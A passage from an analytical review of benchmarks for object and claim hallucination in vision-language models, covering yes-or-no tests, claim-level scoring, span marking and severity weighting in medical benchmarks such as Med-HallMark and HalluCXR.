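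| | Model says it is in the image | Model says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | true description | "hallucination" in imagination |
| Object absent | hallucination in description | true imagination |

Hal-D is the share of false cases in the first column, and Hal-I is the share in the second. CHAIR counts both cells in the bottom row as hallucinations. When writing stories, GPT-4o had a Hal-D of 10.8% and LLaVA-1.5 had 21.9%, but the published figures imply CHAIR scores of about 31% for both. GPT-4o was wrong half as often about the objects it treated as being in the image, but it also mentioned more objects that it correctly treated as imaginary, and CHAIR counts those as hallucinations.

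The follow-up question works less well when the prompt doesn't ask the model to imagine anything. In plain descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL included 810 absent objects that it later classified as present and 1,121 that it later classified as absent. VOPE counts the 1,121 as true imagination, but both groups would mislead a reader of the description. The later classification shows that the model can give the right answer when asked, but the description is still wrong.

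Hal-I is also a strange measure of hallucination, because the objects it counts as errors are in the image. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a story that mentioned books on a windowsill, then answered that there was no book in the picture. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had guessed the books from context, but the model could equally have a high threshold for answering yes. VTI, a method for reducing hallucination, lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal-D in descriptions from 19.8% to 9.3% but raised its Hal-I from 17.0% to 38.9%, as one would expect if the model had simply become more likely to answer no.

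## Counting errors in free descriptions

Several studies have scored the same models on POPE and on the accuracy of their free descriptions, and the two sets of scores agree poorly. This suggests that POPE does not measure a general tendency to invent objects.

### Yes-or-no scores and descriptions

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 models describe 5,000 MSCOCO images in detail. Three language models then judged each description without seeing the image. For each of the 80 object classes, they answered whether the description implied that the object was present. Each judge answered three wordings of the question, and a verdict counted only if all nine answers agreed.

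THRONE handles remarks about things that might be there, such as a comment that people could enjoy an empty park, better than CHAIR's word matching does. When people checked a sample, about 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE reported were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the result rules out close agreement but not a moderate correlation.

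Kaul and colleagues go further and say that models often improve on one kind of hallucination as they get worse on the other, but the evidence for this is weak. Newer versions of three models did score lower on THRONE than their predecessors, but MiniGPT and LLaMA-Adapter fell by less than a point. Between versions 1.3 and 1.5, LLaVA's main THRONE score fell from 76.5 to 66.8 while its POPE F1 rose from 73.0 to 86.1. On Objects365, which none of the models had trained on, the newer versions of LLaVA and MiniGPT scored higher than the older ones, and LLaMA-Adapter's score did not change.

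THRONE also extends POPE to ask about all 80 classes in every image. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7% on this version, and the paper concludes that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. Most of that drop comes from a higher proportion of questions about absent objects, because the average image lacks more than 76 of the 80 classes. The published figures imply that the share of absent objects LLaVA-1.5 said yes to fell from about 20% to less than 3%, since most of the added questions were about implausible objects. Even so, it said yes to about two absent objects per image. The extended test had a rank correlation of 0.4 with the THRONE benchmark.

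In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared eight models on POPE, MME and detailed descriptions. They used GPT-4o to split each description into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one claim about the roof and one about the chimney. GPT-4o judged each claim against the image and a human-written description. To measure coverage, they had a language model answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image using only the description.

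| Model | POPE F1 | MME total | Claims judged true | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 87.8 | 1,746 | 62.8% | 43.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 87.5 | 1,769 | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 87.5 | 2,190 | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 86.2 | 1,848 | 85.2% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.1 | 1,808 | 56.3% | 30.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 86.1 | 1,391 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 83.2 | 2,269 | 68.9% | 43.6% |
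| GPT-4V | 81.8 | 2,070 | 78.6% | 52.6% |

GPT-4V had the lowest POPE score of the eight models but the second-highest share of true claims. Across all eight, the rank correlation between POPE score and share of true claims is about −0.2. The same correlation for MME's total score is about 0.7, which suggests that a broad test of ability may predict accurate descriptions better than a narrow test of object hallucination. Eight models are too few to be confident of either figure. The POPE scores are also within six points of each other, close enough for label errors to change the order.

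When Lee and colleagues applied claim scoring to correct descriptions written by people, it classified only 62.8% of the claims as true. Adding an object that was not in the image lowered the score to 52.3%, but making some attributes false lowered it only to 60.9%. The measure therefore detects invented objects much better than wrong colours or materials, and its percentages probably understate how accurate descriptions are.

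Results for a single model help explain why the two kinds of test disagree. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. Deleting the objects for which it answered no lowered the share of invented objects from 14.3% to 9.3%. This implies that it answered yes for about 61% of its inventions, although some of those may have been real objects that CHAIR had misjudged.

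The same model accepted only about 2% of the absent objects in POPE's random set. So its answers are related to its descriptions, because it is far more likely to accept an absent object that it has invented in a description. But POPE selects absent objects without using the model's descriptions, so its questions may not include the objects that the model would invent.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each object in its descriptions, real or invented, was in the image. The model said no for about 10% of them, and three object detectors tended to agree. The paper concludes that yes-or-no tests may underestimate hallucination in descriptions. Such tests can also overestimate it, as with InstructBLIP, which said yes to many absent objects on POPE but seldom mentioned one in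 its short captions.

### What counts as one error

Suppose two models describe a photograph of a woman in a kitchen. The first writes "A woman in a red jumper is holding a cup", which claims that there is a woman, that her jumper is red, and that she is holding a cup. The jumper is blue, so one of the three claims is wrong. The second model writes eight sentences containing 20 claims. It gets the jumper right but mentions a clock that isn't there and, in another sentence, puts the kettle on the wrong side of the sink.

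| Measure | Short caption | Long caption | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain an error? | yes | yes | tie |
| Sentences with an error | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | long |
| Invented objects, if the long caption names ten | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | short |
| Wrong claims, as a share | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | long |
| Wrong claims, as a count | 1 | 2 | short |

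If each caption is judged as a whole, the long and short captions are equally bad. Error rate and error count both use the same list of wrong claims, but the long caption has the lower rate while the short one has fewer errors. The short caption also does better when only invented objects are counted, because a wrong colour is not an invented object.

The error rate is the better guide to whether a single detail, such as the colour of the jumper, is true. The number of false claims matters more when someone acts on the whole description, because each false claim could lead to a mistake.

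A smaller unit is the span, which contains only the wrong words. In the short caption, the span is "red". An editor can see from the span what to change, whereas marking the whole sentence wrong would also reject the woman and the cup, which are correct.

### Comparing claims with a reference

HalFscore, a measure introduced in *PerturboLLaVA* (2025), compares a model's description with a detailed one written by a person. GPT-4o turns both into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, with entries such as "clock, on, wall" and "mirror, is, pink". It then matches the two graphs, and the score combines accuracy with completeness:

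precision = matched concepts ÷ all concepts in the model's description

recall = matched concepts ÷ all concepts in the human description

HalFscore = harmonic mean of precision and recall

If a model's description has 20 concepts, a human's has 25 and 12 match, precision is 60%, recall is 48% and HalFscore is 53%. In tests on 1,000 images, Ovis1.6 did best, with a precision of 61.5% and a recall of 50.3%, while LLaVA-1.5 had 53.3% and 45.8%.

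Low precision does not necessarily mean that 40% of what these models write is false. *PerturboLLaVA* defines hallucinated concepts as those that contradict the human description, but its precision formula gives credit only for concepts that match it. A true detail that the annotator left out neither matches nor contradicts the description. If GPT-4o counts such details as hallucinations, they lower a model's score even though they are correct.

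HalFscore can rank models differently from CHAIR. RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on another model's feedback, had an invented object in 18.1% of its captions, compared with 36.1% for the method that *PerturboLLaVA* proposes. Yet RLAIF-V's HalFscore precision was lower, at 57.7% compared with 59.5%. A model can evidently invent fewer objects from MSCOCO's 80 classes and still make many other mistakes.

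Two claim-level measures can disagree as well. VCD, the contrastive method that did badly in the analysis of POPE results, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision on HalFscore from 53.3% to 58.8%. But it lowered the share of true claims from 52.8% to 44.6% on the measure used by Lee and colleagues. The images and prompts differed, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one measure is wrong, but a gain on either is weak evidence that a method makes descriptions more accurate in general.

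*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROVE, a benchmark of specific open questions, such as what is written on a wall or what condition some carts are in. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from graphs built from detailed human captions. For each question, it also wrote a short program to look up the answer in the graph, and the team discarded the question if the program failed or returned a different answer. After further filtering, 10,600 questions remained. Three people checked each of 170 questions, and the majority judged 98.2% of the reference answers correct.

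The programs check the benchmark's own questions and answers. To score a model, PROVE breaks its reply into small facts and calculates helpfulness and truthfulness. Helpfulness is the share of facts in the reference answer that the reply contains, ignoring any already given in the question. Truthfulness is the share of facts in the reply that either the caption's graph or the image supports. Checking the image matters because a reply such as "four labradoodle puppies" may be right about the breed even if the caption mentions only puppies.

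Among 12 models, GPT-4o was the most helpful (57.9%) and LLaVA-1.5-7B the most truthful (87.3%). The results suggest that newer and larger models have become more helpful without becoming more truthful. Between InternVL2's smallest and largest versions, for example, helpfulness rose from 52.2% to 54.6% while truthfulness fell from 83.7% to 82.2%. Prabhu and colleagues describe a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness, but their figures support this weaker conclusion better, because a general trade-off would produce a negative correlation across models and the correlation was 0.1.

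PROVE's truthfulness scores are also less reliable than its helpfulness scores. The correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for truthfulness and 0.81 for helpfulness, and PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average. In one example, a pocket watch shows 8:30. GPT-4o answered 10:10 and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 12:00, yet both replies scored about 75 for helpfulness and slightly more for truthfulness. This is probably because PROVE matches facts by how similar their wording is, and two statements about the time on a watch are worded similarly even when the times differ.

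### Marking the wrong words

In *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model receives an image, a question and an answer, and has to mark the wrong words in the answer. The benchmark therefore measures how well models find errors, rather than how many they make. It has 2,155 items, nearly half of them solutions to mathematical problems.

Its main score, F1IoU, borrows a rule from object detection. A marked span matches a labelled one if the words they share make up at least half of all the words that either covers. The score is then

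F1IoU = 2 × matches ÷ (marked spans + labelled spans)

Suppose an answer lists "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", and "cup" and "plate" are labelled as wrong. A model marks only "a plate". The marked span and the label "plate" cover two words between them and share one, which is just enough for a match. With one match, one marked span and two labelled spans, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If the model had marked "and a plate", the overlap would have been a third, too small for a match, and the score would have been zero.

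GPT-4o did best of nine general-purpose models, with an average F1IoU of 40.59% when it analysed the answer before marking it. On the two sets about ordinary photographs, it scored only 35.7% and 30.3%. Cai and colleagues also trained a much smaller model specifically for the task, and it reached 53.8%. The models were also poor at recognising answers with no errors, with an F1 of 39.0% for the specialised model and 29.7% for the best general-purpose one. The general-purpose models date from around 2024, so current ones may do considerably better, but the results are a reason for caution about the many benchmarks from that period that rely on GPT-4o or similar models to find errors.

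For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) collected 6,854 descriptions written by 12 models, and 211 people marked the errors in them. The paper sorts errors into six types: objects, attributes, numbers, written text, relations, and facts such as the name of a person or place. ZINA classifies each error by type and suggests a correction.

In ZINA, one model lists the wrong spans, an ordinary program marks them in the text, and a second model reviews each mark in context. A program inserts the marks because a model that copies out the whole description while marking it can accidentally change other words. GPT-4o, for example, changed "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine". ZINA's F1 for finding and classifying errors was 45.2%, compared with 29.4% for GPT-4o, but ZINA still missed many errors.

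Both systems received a detailed human description of the image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's F1 only from 29.4% to 27.0%, so most of its performance apparently came from comparing two texts. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a person who uploads a new photograph has no such description to supply.

The error types help explain why POPE is such a poor guide to errors in descriptions. Only 30% of the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions concerned objects, while 35% concerned attributes and 12% written text. The proportions depend on the method, however. HalFscore uses images from the same collection, but more than half of the errors in the models it tested concerned objects and less than a fifth concerned attributes.

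### Saying little and saying much

In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, Idefics2-8B had the highest share of true claims, 85.2%, but its descriptions covered only 13.4% of the questions about the images. GPT-4V had a lower share of true claims, 78.6%, but its descriptions covered 52.6% of the questions. Someone who can't see the image would probably learn much more from GPT-4V, although a ranking by accuracy alone puts Idefics2-8B first.

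Any score based only on errors has this problem. In the kitchen example, a model that wrote "A woman is holding a cup" would make two true claims and no false ones, so it would beat the 20-claim caption on both error rate and error count. Suppose a full human description contains 30 claims, including all 18 that the long caption gets right. The brief caption has 100% precision and 7% recall, while the long one has 90% precision and 60% recall. Their F1 scores are 12.5% and 72%.

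*REVAL* (2025) found that the older BLIP2-Flan-T5-XL hallucinated less than more advanced models because it wrote so little. Training can also shorten a model's captions. *PerturboLLaVA* added misleading text to training questions so that the model would learn to rely on the image. Moving from the mildest to the strongest version of this training cut the average caption length from 89 to 78 and the share of captions with an invented object from 36.1% to 32.3%. HalFscore precision barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.7%, and recall fell from 46.5% to 46.1%. Much of the extra improvement on CHAIR may therefore have come from writing less.

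Adding recall doesn't settle how much completeness is worth. Kaul and colleagues use a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Over all the objects in the MSCOCO test, InstructBLIP had a precision of 70.8% and a recall of 74.3%, while MiniGPT-4 had 81.7% and 59.8%. InstructBLIP has the higher F1 (72.5 to 69.0), but MiniGPT-4 has the higher F0.5 (76.1 to 71.5), which gives more weight to precision. Publishing precision and recall separately lets readers decide how to weight them.

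When a model leaves out whatever it is unsure of, its descriptions become more accurate but less complete. Lee and colleagues corrected GPT-4V's descriptions by having another model check each claim. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B as the checker, the share of true claims rose from 77.1% to 85.3%, but coverage fell from 53.5% to 48.4%, because the weaker model rejected details that GPT-4V had described correctly. With InternVL-Chat-V1.5, a better checker, the share of true claims rose to 82.1% and coverage stayed at 53.5%.

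Training can improve precision and recall at once. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering. Its precision on THRONE, averaged over the classes, rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, and its recall rose from 56.4% to 77.0%. Part of the gain may come from practice with MSCOCO's labels, which THRONE also uses. The model's F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

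Even the most detailed of these scores gives errors equal weight. ZINA can identify a colour error in a description, locate it and give the correct colour, but its F1 counts a jumper wrongly called red the same as a traffic light wrongly called green.

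## Grading how serious an error is

Many researchers object to giving every error equal weight. Ehud Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), gives the example of a program that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient and wrongly reports that someone was vomiting. A false report about the patient could lead to the wrong care, while one about the patient's wife would probably make no difference, but a binary metric counts one error in either case.

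The argument against equal weights has three premises:

1. Errors differ in how much harm they do.
2. A count that weights every error equally cannot show this.
3. A score that people use to choose or train models should show it.

If all three are true, such a score should weight some errors more than others. Reiter concludes that a system that hallucinates more can be preferable to one that hallucinates less, if fewer of its hallucinations do damage.

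Errors differ in harm, but the harm can be hard to judge from the error alone. If a patient came in with stomach pain, a supposedly harmless error, such as a false report that the patient's wife was vomiting, could affect the patient's care by leading the doctor to suspect food poisoning.

### Does harm belong in a general benchmark?

One could object that a general benchmark shouldn't consider harm, because its designers don't know how people will use the models. Getting the colour of a car wrong hardly matters in a holiday album but could matter a great deal in a police report.

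No single set of weights suits everyone. Weighting all errors equally is also a choice, and probably not exactly right for any use. A benchmark can also report errors by type and let readers choose the weights. The invented example below gives the number of errors that two models make in 100 descriptions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong colours | 12 | 4 |
| Misread numbers | 2 | 6 |
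| Total, equal weights | 14 | 10 |
| Total for a clothes shop (colours × 3) | 38 | 18 |
| Total for a pharmacy (numbers × 10) | 32 | 64 |

The shop should choose model B, which also has the lower equal-weight total, but the pharmacy should choose model A.

If a benchmark has only one use, its designers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each error. Reiter cites researchers who grade errors in tourism texts by their impact on the business, and a machine translation scheme with three levels of severity.

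A count that weights every error equally ignores how serious each one is, but it will still rank models correctly if serious errors make up the same share of every model's errors. Medical benchmarks can test whether that share is the same across models, because they grade errors by their effect on diagnosis and treatment.

### Clinical consequence

Med-HallMark, introduced in *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), asks models to answer questions about medical images and write reports on them. Its MediHall Score gives each answer, or each sentence of a report, a value between 0 and 1.

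| Tier | Value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.0 | naming the wrong organ, inventing a lesion on a normal image |
| Critical | 0.2 | naming the wrong type of disease, inventing another lesion on an abnormal image |
| Attribute | 0.4 | wrong size, shape, location or number |
| Prompt-induced | 0.6 | error caused by a misleading question |
| Minor | 0.8 | wrong type of scan |
| Correct | 1.0 | none |

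Three doctors labelled the answers in the dataset, and a model trained partly on their labels grades new ones.

On the questions, the grades added very little to plain accuracy. The 12 models' accuracy ranged from 2% to 35% and their MediHall Scores from 0.36 to 0.59, and the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order. Since a correct answer is worth 1, the average value of a model's wrong answers is (score − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is (0.53 − 0.28) ÷ 0.72 = 0.35. For all 12 models it lies between 0.32 and 0.37, so their wrong answers were about equally serious on average. One likely reason is that the tier depends largely on the topic of the question, and all the models answered the same questions. Mistaking an organ is graded as catastrophic, for example, while mistaking the type of scan is graded as minor.

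A newer benchmark points the other way. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, asking for a description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding and a list of possible diagnoses. Severity 1 means no clinical impact, 2 means unnecessary follow-up, and 3 means the wrong treatment or a missed finding. A Gemini model graded the outputs of five of the models:

| Model | Outputs with any error (keyword check) | Errors found by the judge | Outputs with a severe error (judge) |
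|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 4,927 | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 8,542 | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 8,057 | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 9,519 | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 8,501 | 80.2% |

LLaVA-NeXT had a lower overall error rate than Gemini 3 Flash but a much higher rate of severe errors. These two rates come from different detectors, so LLaVA-NeXT can have more outputs with a severe error than with any error at all. The judge's counts alone allow a fairer comparison. By those counts, LLaVA-NeXT's outputs contained only 6% more errors than Gemini's, but 1.7 times as many of its outputs had a severe error. Counting all errors equally would hide most of that difference.

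Some of the gap could come from bias, because a Gemini model graded Gemini's outputs. GPT-5.1 graded a sample as a second judge and matched the first judge on severe errors about 76% of the time.

Wang and Li also report that normal X-rays had the highest share of severe errors, 51.9%, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% for abnormal ones. This follows partly from the rubric, whose example of a severe error is inventing a collapsed lung on a normal image.

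The two medical benchmarks score omissions differently. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and a model writes only that the ribs, lungs and heart are visible. Med-HallMark treats this report as fully correct because it contains nothing false. HalluCXR counts the missed finding as an error, possibly of severity 3. Med-HallMark's treatment of omissions helps explain why MiniGPT-4 had the best score on its reports (0.88) but the second worst on its questions (0.38).

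Averaging over sentences makes the MediHall Score even more lenient for reports. A ten-sentence report scores 0.9 whether it has one catastrophic error or five minor ones. A model could raise its score by adding obvious but true sentences.

*MedHallTune* (2025), which presents another medical benchmark, calls Med-HallMark's tiers "overly subjective". A more specific problem is that the prompt-induced tier describes the cause of an error instead of its consequence. A misleading question could lead a model to invent a tumour, and that error would be no less dangerous to the patient than the same error made in response to a neutral question.

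### The risk attached to a question

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, grade general questions as well as medical ones. Their benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions, 900 of them yes-or-no. (Fuzzing means altering the questions and images to provoke more errors. It raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.8% to 36.5%.)

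The annotators gave each question a risk level from 1 to 5, according to how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about the colour of a car has level 1. The levels then serve as weights:

risk-weighted score = sum of (risk × hallucination score) ÷ sum of risks

Suppose a test has two questions, one about the colour of a car (risk 1) and one about bleeding on a brain scan (risk 5). A model that gets only the car question wrong has a hallucination rate of 1/6, or 17%, and a model that gets only the scan question wrong has a rate of 5/6, or 83%. Without weighting by risk, both would have a rate of 50%. This method would work for POPE's questions too.

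The formula treats a ranking as a measurement. Level 5 is worse than level 1, but the scale doesn't establish that it is exactly five times as bad. Missing a brain haemorrhage is surely more than five times as bad as mistaking the colour of a car. Med-HallMark's equal steps of 0.2 have the same weakness.

Risk levels are also assigned to questions rather than answers, so if a tumour measures 1 mm, the answers "3 mm" and "30 mm" have the same risk level, although only the larger figure might lead to surgery. HalluCXR could grade the two answers differently because its judge considers what the model wrote.

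Zhou and colleagues have a separate measure that can distinguish such answers. A GPT model splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a severity between 0 and 1, and the score is the average. Models can rank differently on this measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated in fewer of its answers than GLM-4.6V-Flash (29.8% compared with 34.6%), but its average severity was higher (45.5% compared with 42.7%). The two measures also detect errors in different ways, so grading severity may not explain the whole reversal.

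On yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a severity score of 18.0%, the same as its plain error rate. A one-word answer is a single claim that is either right or wrong, so the judge has little to grade. On open questions, the two figures differ, at 65.0% and 38.1%.

The risk levels have had little influence on the published rankings so far, because the paper's main results weight every question equally. Zhou and colleagues use the risk-weighted versions to compare their measures with human judgements. They also have GPT models grade each whole answer from 0 to 10, and this grade agreed with human judgements better than the average over claims did.

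### Confidence and detail

An invented answer may do more harm if it sounds certain. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, made 600 synthetic images in which one detail is missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. They then asked three models for that detail in five ways, from a mild question to an order that forbids refusal. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer without seeing the image:

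| Grade | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | refuses or explains that the detail is not visible |
| 2 | describes the object without giving the detail |
| 3 | offers a vague, partial or hedged guess |
| 4 | states one specific detail with confidence |
| 5 | gives an elaborate or structured invention |

Grades 1 and 2 do not count as hallucinations. People separately marked whether each answer contained a hallucination, so the paper can report both frequency and severity.

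Both rose sharply between the mildest prompt and the next one. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the more demanding tone, but the format also changed. The mildest prompt requires a yes or no on whether the detail is clearly visible, while the other four ask for the detail itself. In one example, a model answered that the time on a watch was not clearly visible, but gave it as 3:13, with varying confidence, for all four other prompts. As with the magazine questions in PVFH-Bench, the model correctly answered "no" to one question and still invented an answer to another.

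As the prompts grew stronger, the severity of MiniCPM-V's errors peaked at the fourth prompt and fell at the harshest, where severity was still high for both Qwen models. Frequency and severity did not always rise and fall together. For Qwen2-VL, severity fell between the second and third prompts, and frequency fell between the third and fourth.

The average grade depends on how often a model hallucinates as well as how severely, because it includes answers that contain no hallucination. Five refusals and five elaborate inventions average 3, the same as ten hedged guesses. Averaging only grades 3 to 5 would show more clearly how severe the hallucinations were.

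The paper also treats hedging inconsistently. The people marking hallucination frequency counted appropriately uncertain answers as free of hallucination, but a hedged guess gets a severity score of 3, which is labeled an emerging hallucination in the rubric.

This scale would not separate the two errors in Reiter's example, "The patient was vomiting" and "The patient's wife was vomiting", because they are equally confident and specific. Both would get a 4. The scale can also reverse the order a clinician would choose. "The dose looks like 50 mg, but I'm not sure" gets a 3, while a confident mistake about the name on a conference badge gets a 4.

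### Overall grades from a judge model

Other benchmarks use a judge model, a language model that marks another model's answers, to give a single overall grade. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* because they found that yes-or-no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions. It has 96 open-ended questions about photographs, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 using a reference answer.

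| Grade | Contains a hallucination? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | very, with good reasoning |
| 5 | no | very |
| 4 | no | somewhat |
| 3 | no | not at all |
| 2 | yes | very |
| 1 | yes | somewhat |
| 0 | yes | not at all |

This scale combines a yes-or-no verdict on hallucination with a grade for how much the answer tells the user, so it doesn't measure how serious an error is. A detailed answer with a dangerous error can get a 2, while a shorter answer with a trivial error gets a 1.

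One of the paper's examples shows how much the score depends on the binary verdict. The question is where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas." The original LLaVA answered only that it was an airport. A version trained on human feedback named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that the sign gave the airport's name. The paper presents this answer as more helpful, but Houston has two large airports and the slogan doesn't identify either. The answer can score at most 2 if the judge marks it as a hallucination, but could score 5 or 6 otherwise. The paper reports that its training improved MMHal-Bench results by 60% over other models.

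GAVIE, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), prompts GPT-4 to act as a teacher and mark each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and again for relevancy. GPT-4 works from a written list of the objects in the image and their positions, along with captions of parts of the image. In the paper's comparison with human ratings, the six systems' average marks ranged from 0.91 to 6.58 for accuracy and from 1.79 to 8.46 for relevancy. The systems ranked in the same order on both marks, which suggests that GPT-4 may not have separated accuracy from relevancy very well.

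GAVIE and MMHal-Bench can give quite different scores to a long answer with one small mistake. MMHal-Bench gives it at most 2 out of 6, while GAVIE might well give it 8 out of 10 for accuracy. GAVIE is more flexible, but the reason for a given mark is harder to check, since its instructions set no fixed deduction for an invented object or a wrong colour.

### Distance in meaning

A scheme can also grade errors by how far the model's words are from the right ones. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, argue that if an image shows a dog, "wolf" is a smaller error than "potato". Their measure works in three steps:

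1. ChatGPT lists the objects in the model's caption and in captions written by people. An object detector adds what it finds in the image.
2. A text model turns each object's name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A matching algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects to make the total similarity as high as possible. Each object's similarity to its partner, from 0 to 1, is its score.

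ALOHa gives a caption the score of its worst object, so a caption with one error like "potato" scores the same as a caption with five. CHAIR's per-caption version has the same weakness.

Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on 400 captions in which people had marked the errors. For captions with an error, the object ALOHa scored lowest was wrong 20.3% of the time, while CHAIR identified a wrong object 6.7% of the time. Both figures are low partly because many errors concerned actions or relations, which neither measure covers. Most of ALOHa's advantage came from its wider vocabulary rather than its grading, since a version that required exact matches still reached 18.7%.

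Grading by similarity can make errors harder to find. In a set of MSCOCO captions where researchers had replaced an object with a similar one, such as a bus with a car, CHAIR identified the wrong object 79% of the time and ALOHa only 40%. This test suits CHAIR because all the replaced objects belong to its 80 classes. On a similar set with other objects, CHAIR identified 14% of the errors and ALOHa 45%. In one case, ALOHa gave a high score to "electric guitar" when the picture showed an acoustic one.

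Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to harm. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may have similar names and look alike, but confusing them can be fatal. "Left lung" and "right lung" are also close in meaning, so ALOHa would probably treat a mix-up as a small error. HalluCXR, however, gives errors about location a severity of at least 2 out of 3. ALOHa does not penalise a caption for hedging that an object "may" be there, while the rubric in *Tone Matters* gives a hedged guess a 3.

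### Errors that a model does not recognise

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents HD-DPO, a method that uses severity grades to train models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Here the preferred answer is the model's description after GPT-4V has corrected it, and the other is the original. GPT-4V also explains each error and assigns it to one of six types: object, attribute, position, action, number or miscellaneous.

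Each false sentence then gets a severity score, which is the product of two numbers. One comes from a self-check, in which the model has to judge its own sentence:

- 0.5 if it recognises that the sentence contains a hallucination
- 1 if it recognises this only after reading GPT-4V's explanation
- 1.5 if it still does not recognise it

The other number is 1 for a sentence with one type of error, plus 0.5 for each additional type. This total is multiplied by 1.2 if one of the types is "object".

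In the paper's main example, a model describes a child sitting behind a woman, but the image shows two children next to her. The sentence has two types of error, number and position, which gives a factor of 1.5. The model detects neither in its self-check, which gives another factor of 1.5, so the severity is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Another sentence calls a black car blue. It has one type of error, which the model detects, so its severity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

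The score for the whole description is the average of the false sentences' scores, weighted by each sentence's length in tokens. If these two sentences were the only false ones and had 12 and 9 tokens, the description's score would be (12 × 2.25 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 21 = 1.5.

Only 6.1% of the false sentences contained more than one type of error, so severity in HD-DPO depends mainly on the self-check. The score therefore reflects whether the model can identify its own mistake more than how much the mistake could harm someone. If a model invents a pedestrian in the road but identifies the error when asked, the severity is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If it gets the colour of a parked car wrong and does not identify the error, the severity is 1.5. A scale based on harm would almost certainly rate the invented pedestrian as more serious.

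Grading errors by this self-check may be sensible for training, since errors that a model cannot recognise are probably harder to remove. As a benchmark score, it would be flawed because the self-check is a yes-or-no question. A model that always answered yes would be counted as recognising every error and get the lowest severity each time. The same false sentence could also get different severities for different models.

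Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method to LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time:

| Training | Captions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 58% | 2.15 |
| Ordinary DPO, random images | 6.1% | 51% | 2.32 |
| Ordinary DPO, images chosen to provoke errors | 5.6% | 49% | 2.37 |
| Severity added to the training objective | 4.5% | 44% | 2.51 |
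| Severity also used to direct visual attention | 4.1% | 41% | 2.60 |

The share of captions with an invented object fell by 43 points, and ordinary DPO accounts for 41 of them. The paper reports neither the length of the captions nor how much of the image they cover, so some of that drop could come from shorter captions. The severity scores seem to have helped more on MMHal-Bench, but the fall from 49% to 41% is a difference of about eight answers out of 96.

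The experiment also lacks a control trained with the same severity scores assigned to descriptions at random. The score changes how strongly training pushes the model away from each false description, and changing that strength could help even if the scores were meaningless. Because CHAIR and MMHal-Bench do not grade errors by harm, the results do not show whether HD-DPO removed the most harmful errors or just more errors in general.

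## Grading how easily people notice an error

The severity score of Xu and colleagues depends on whether a model detects its own mistakes. For users, it matters more whether they notice the mistakes themselves. They can ignore a claim they see is wrong, but will probably believe it if they miss the mistake, even a small one.

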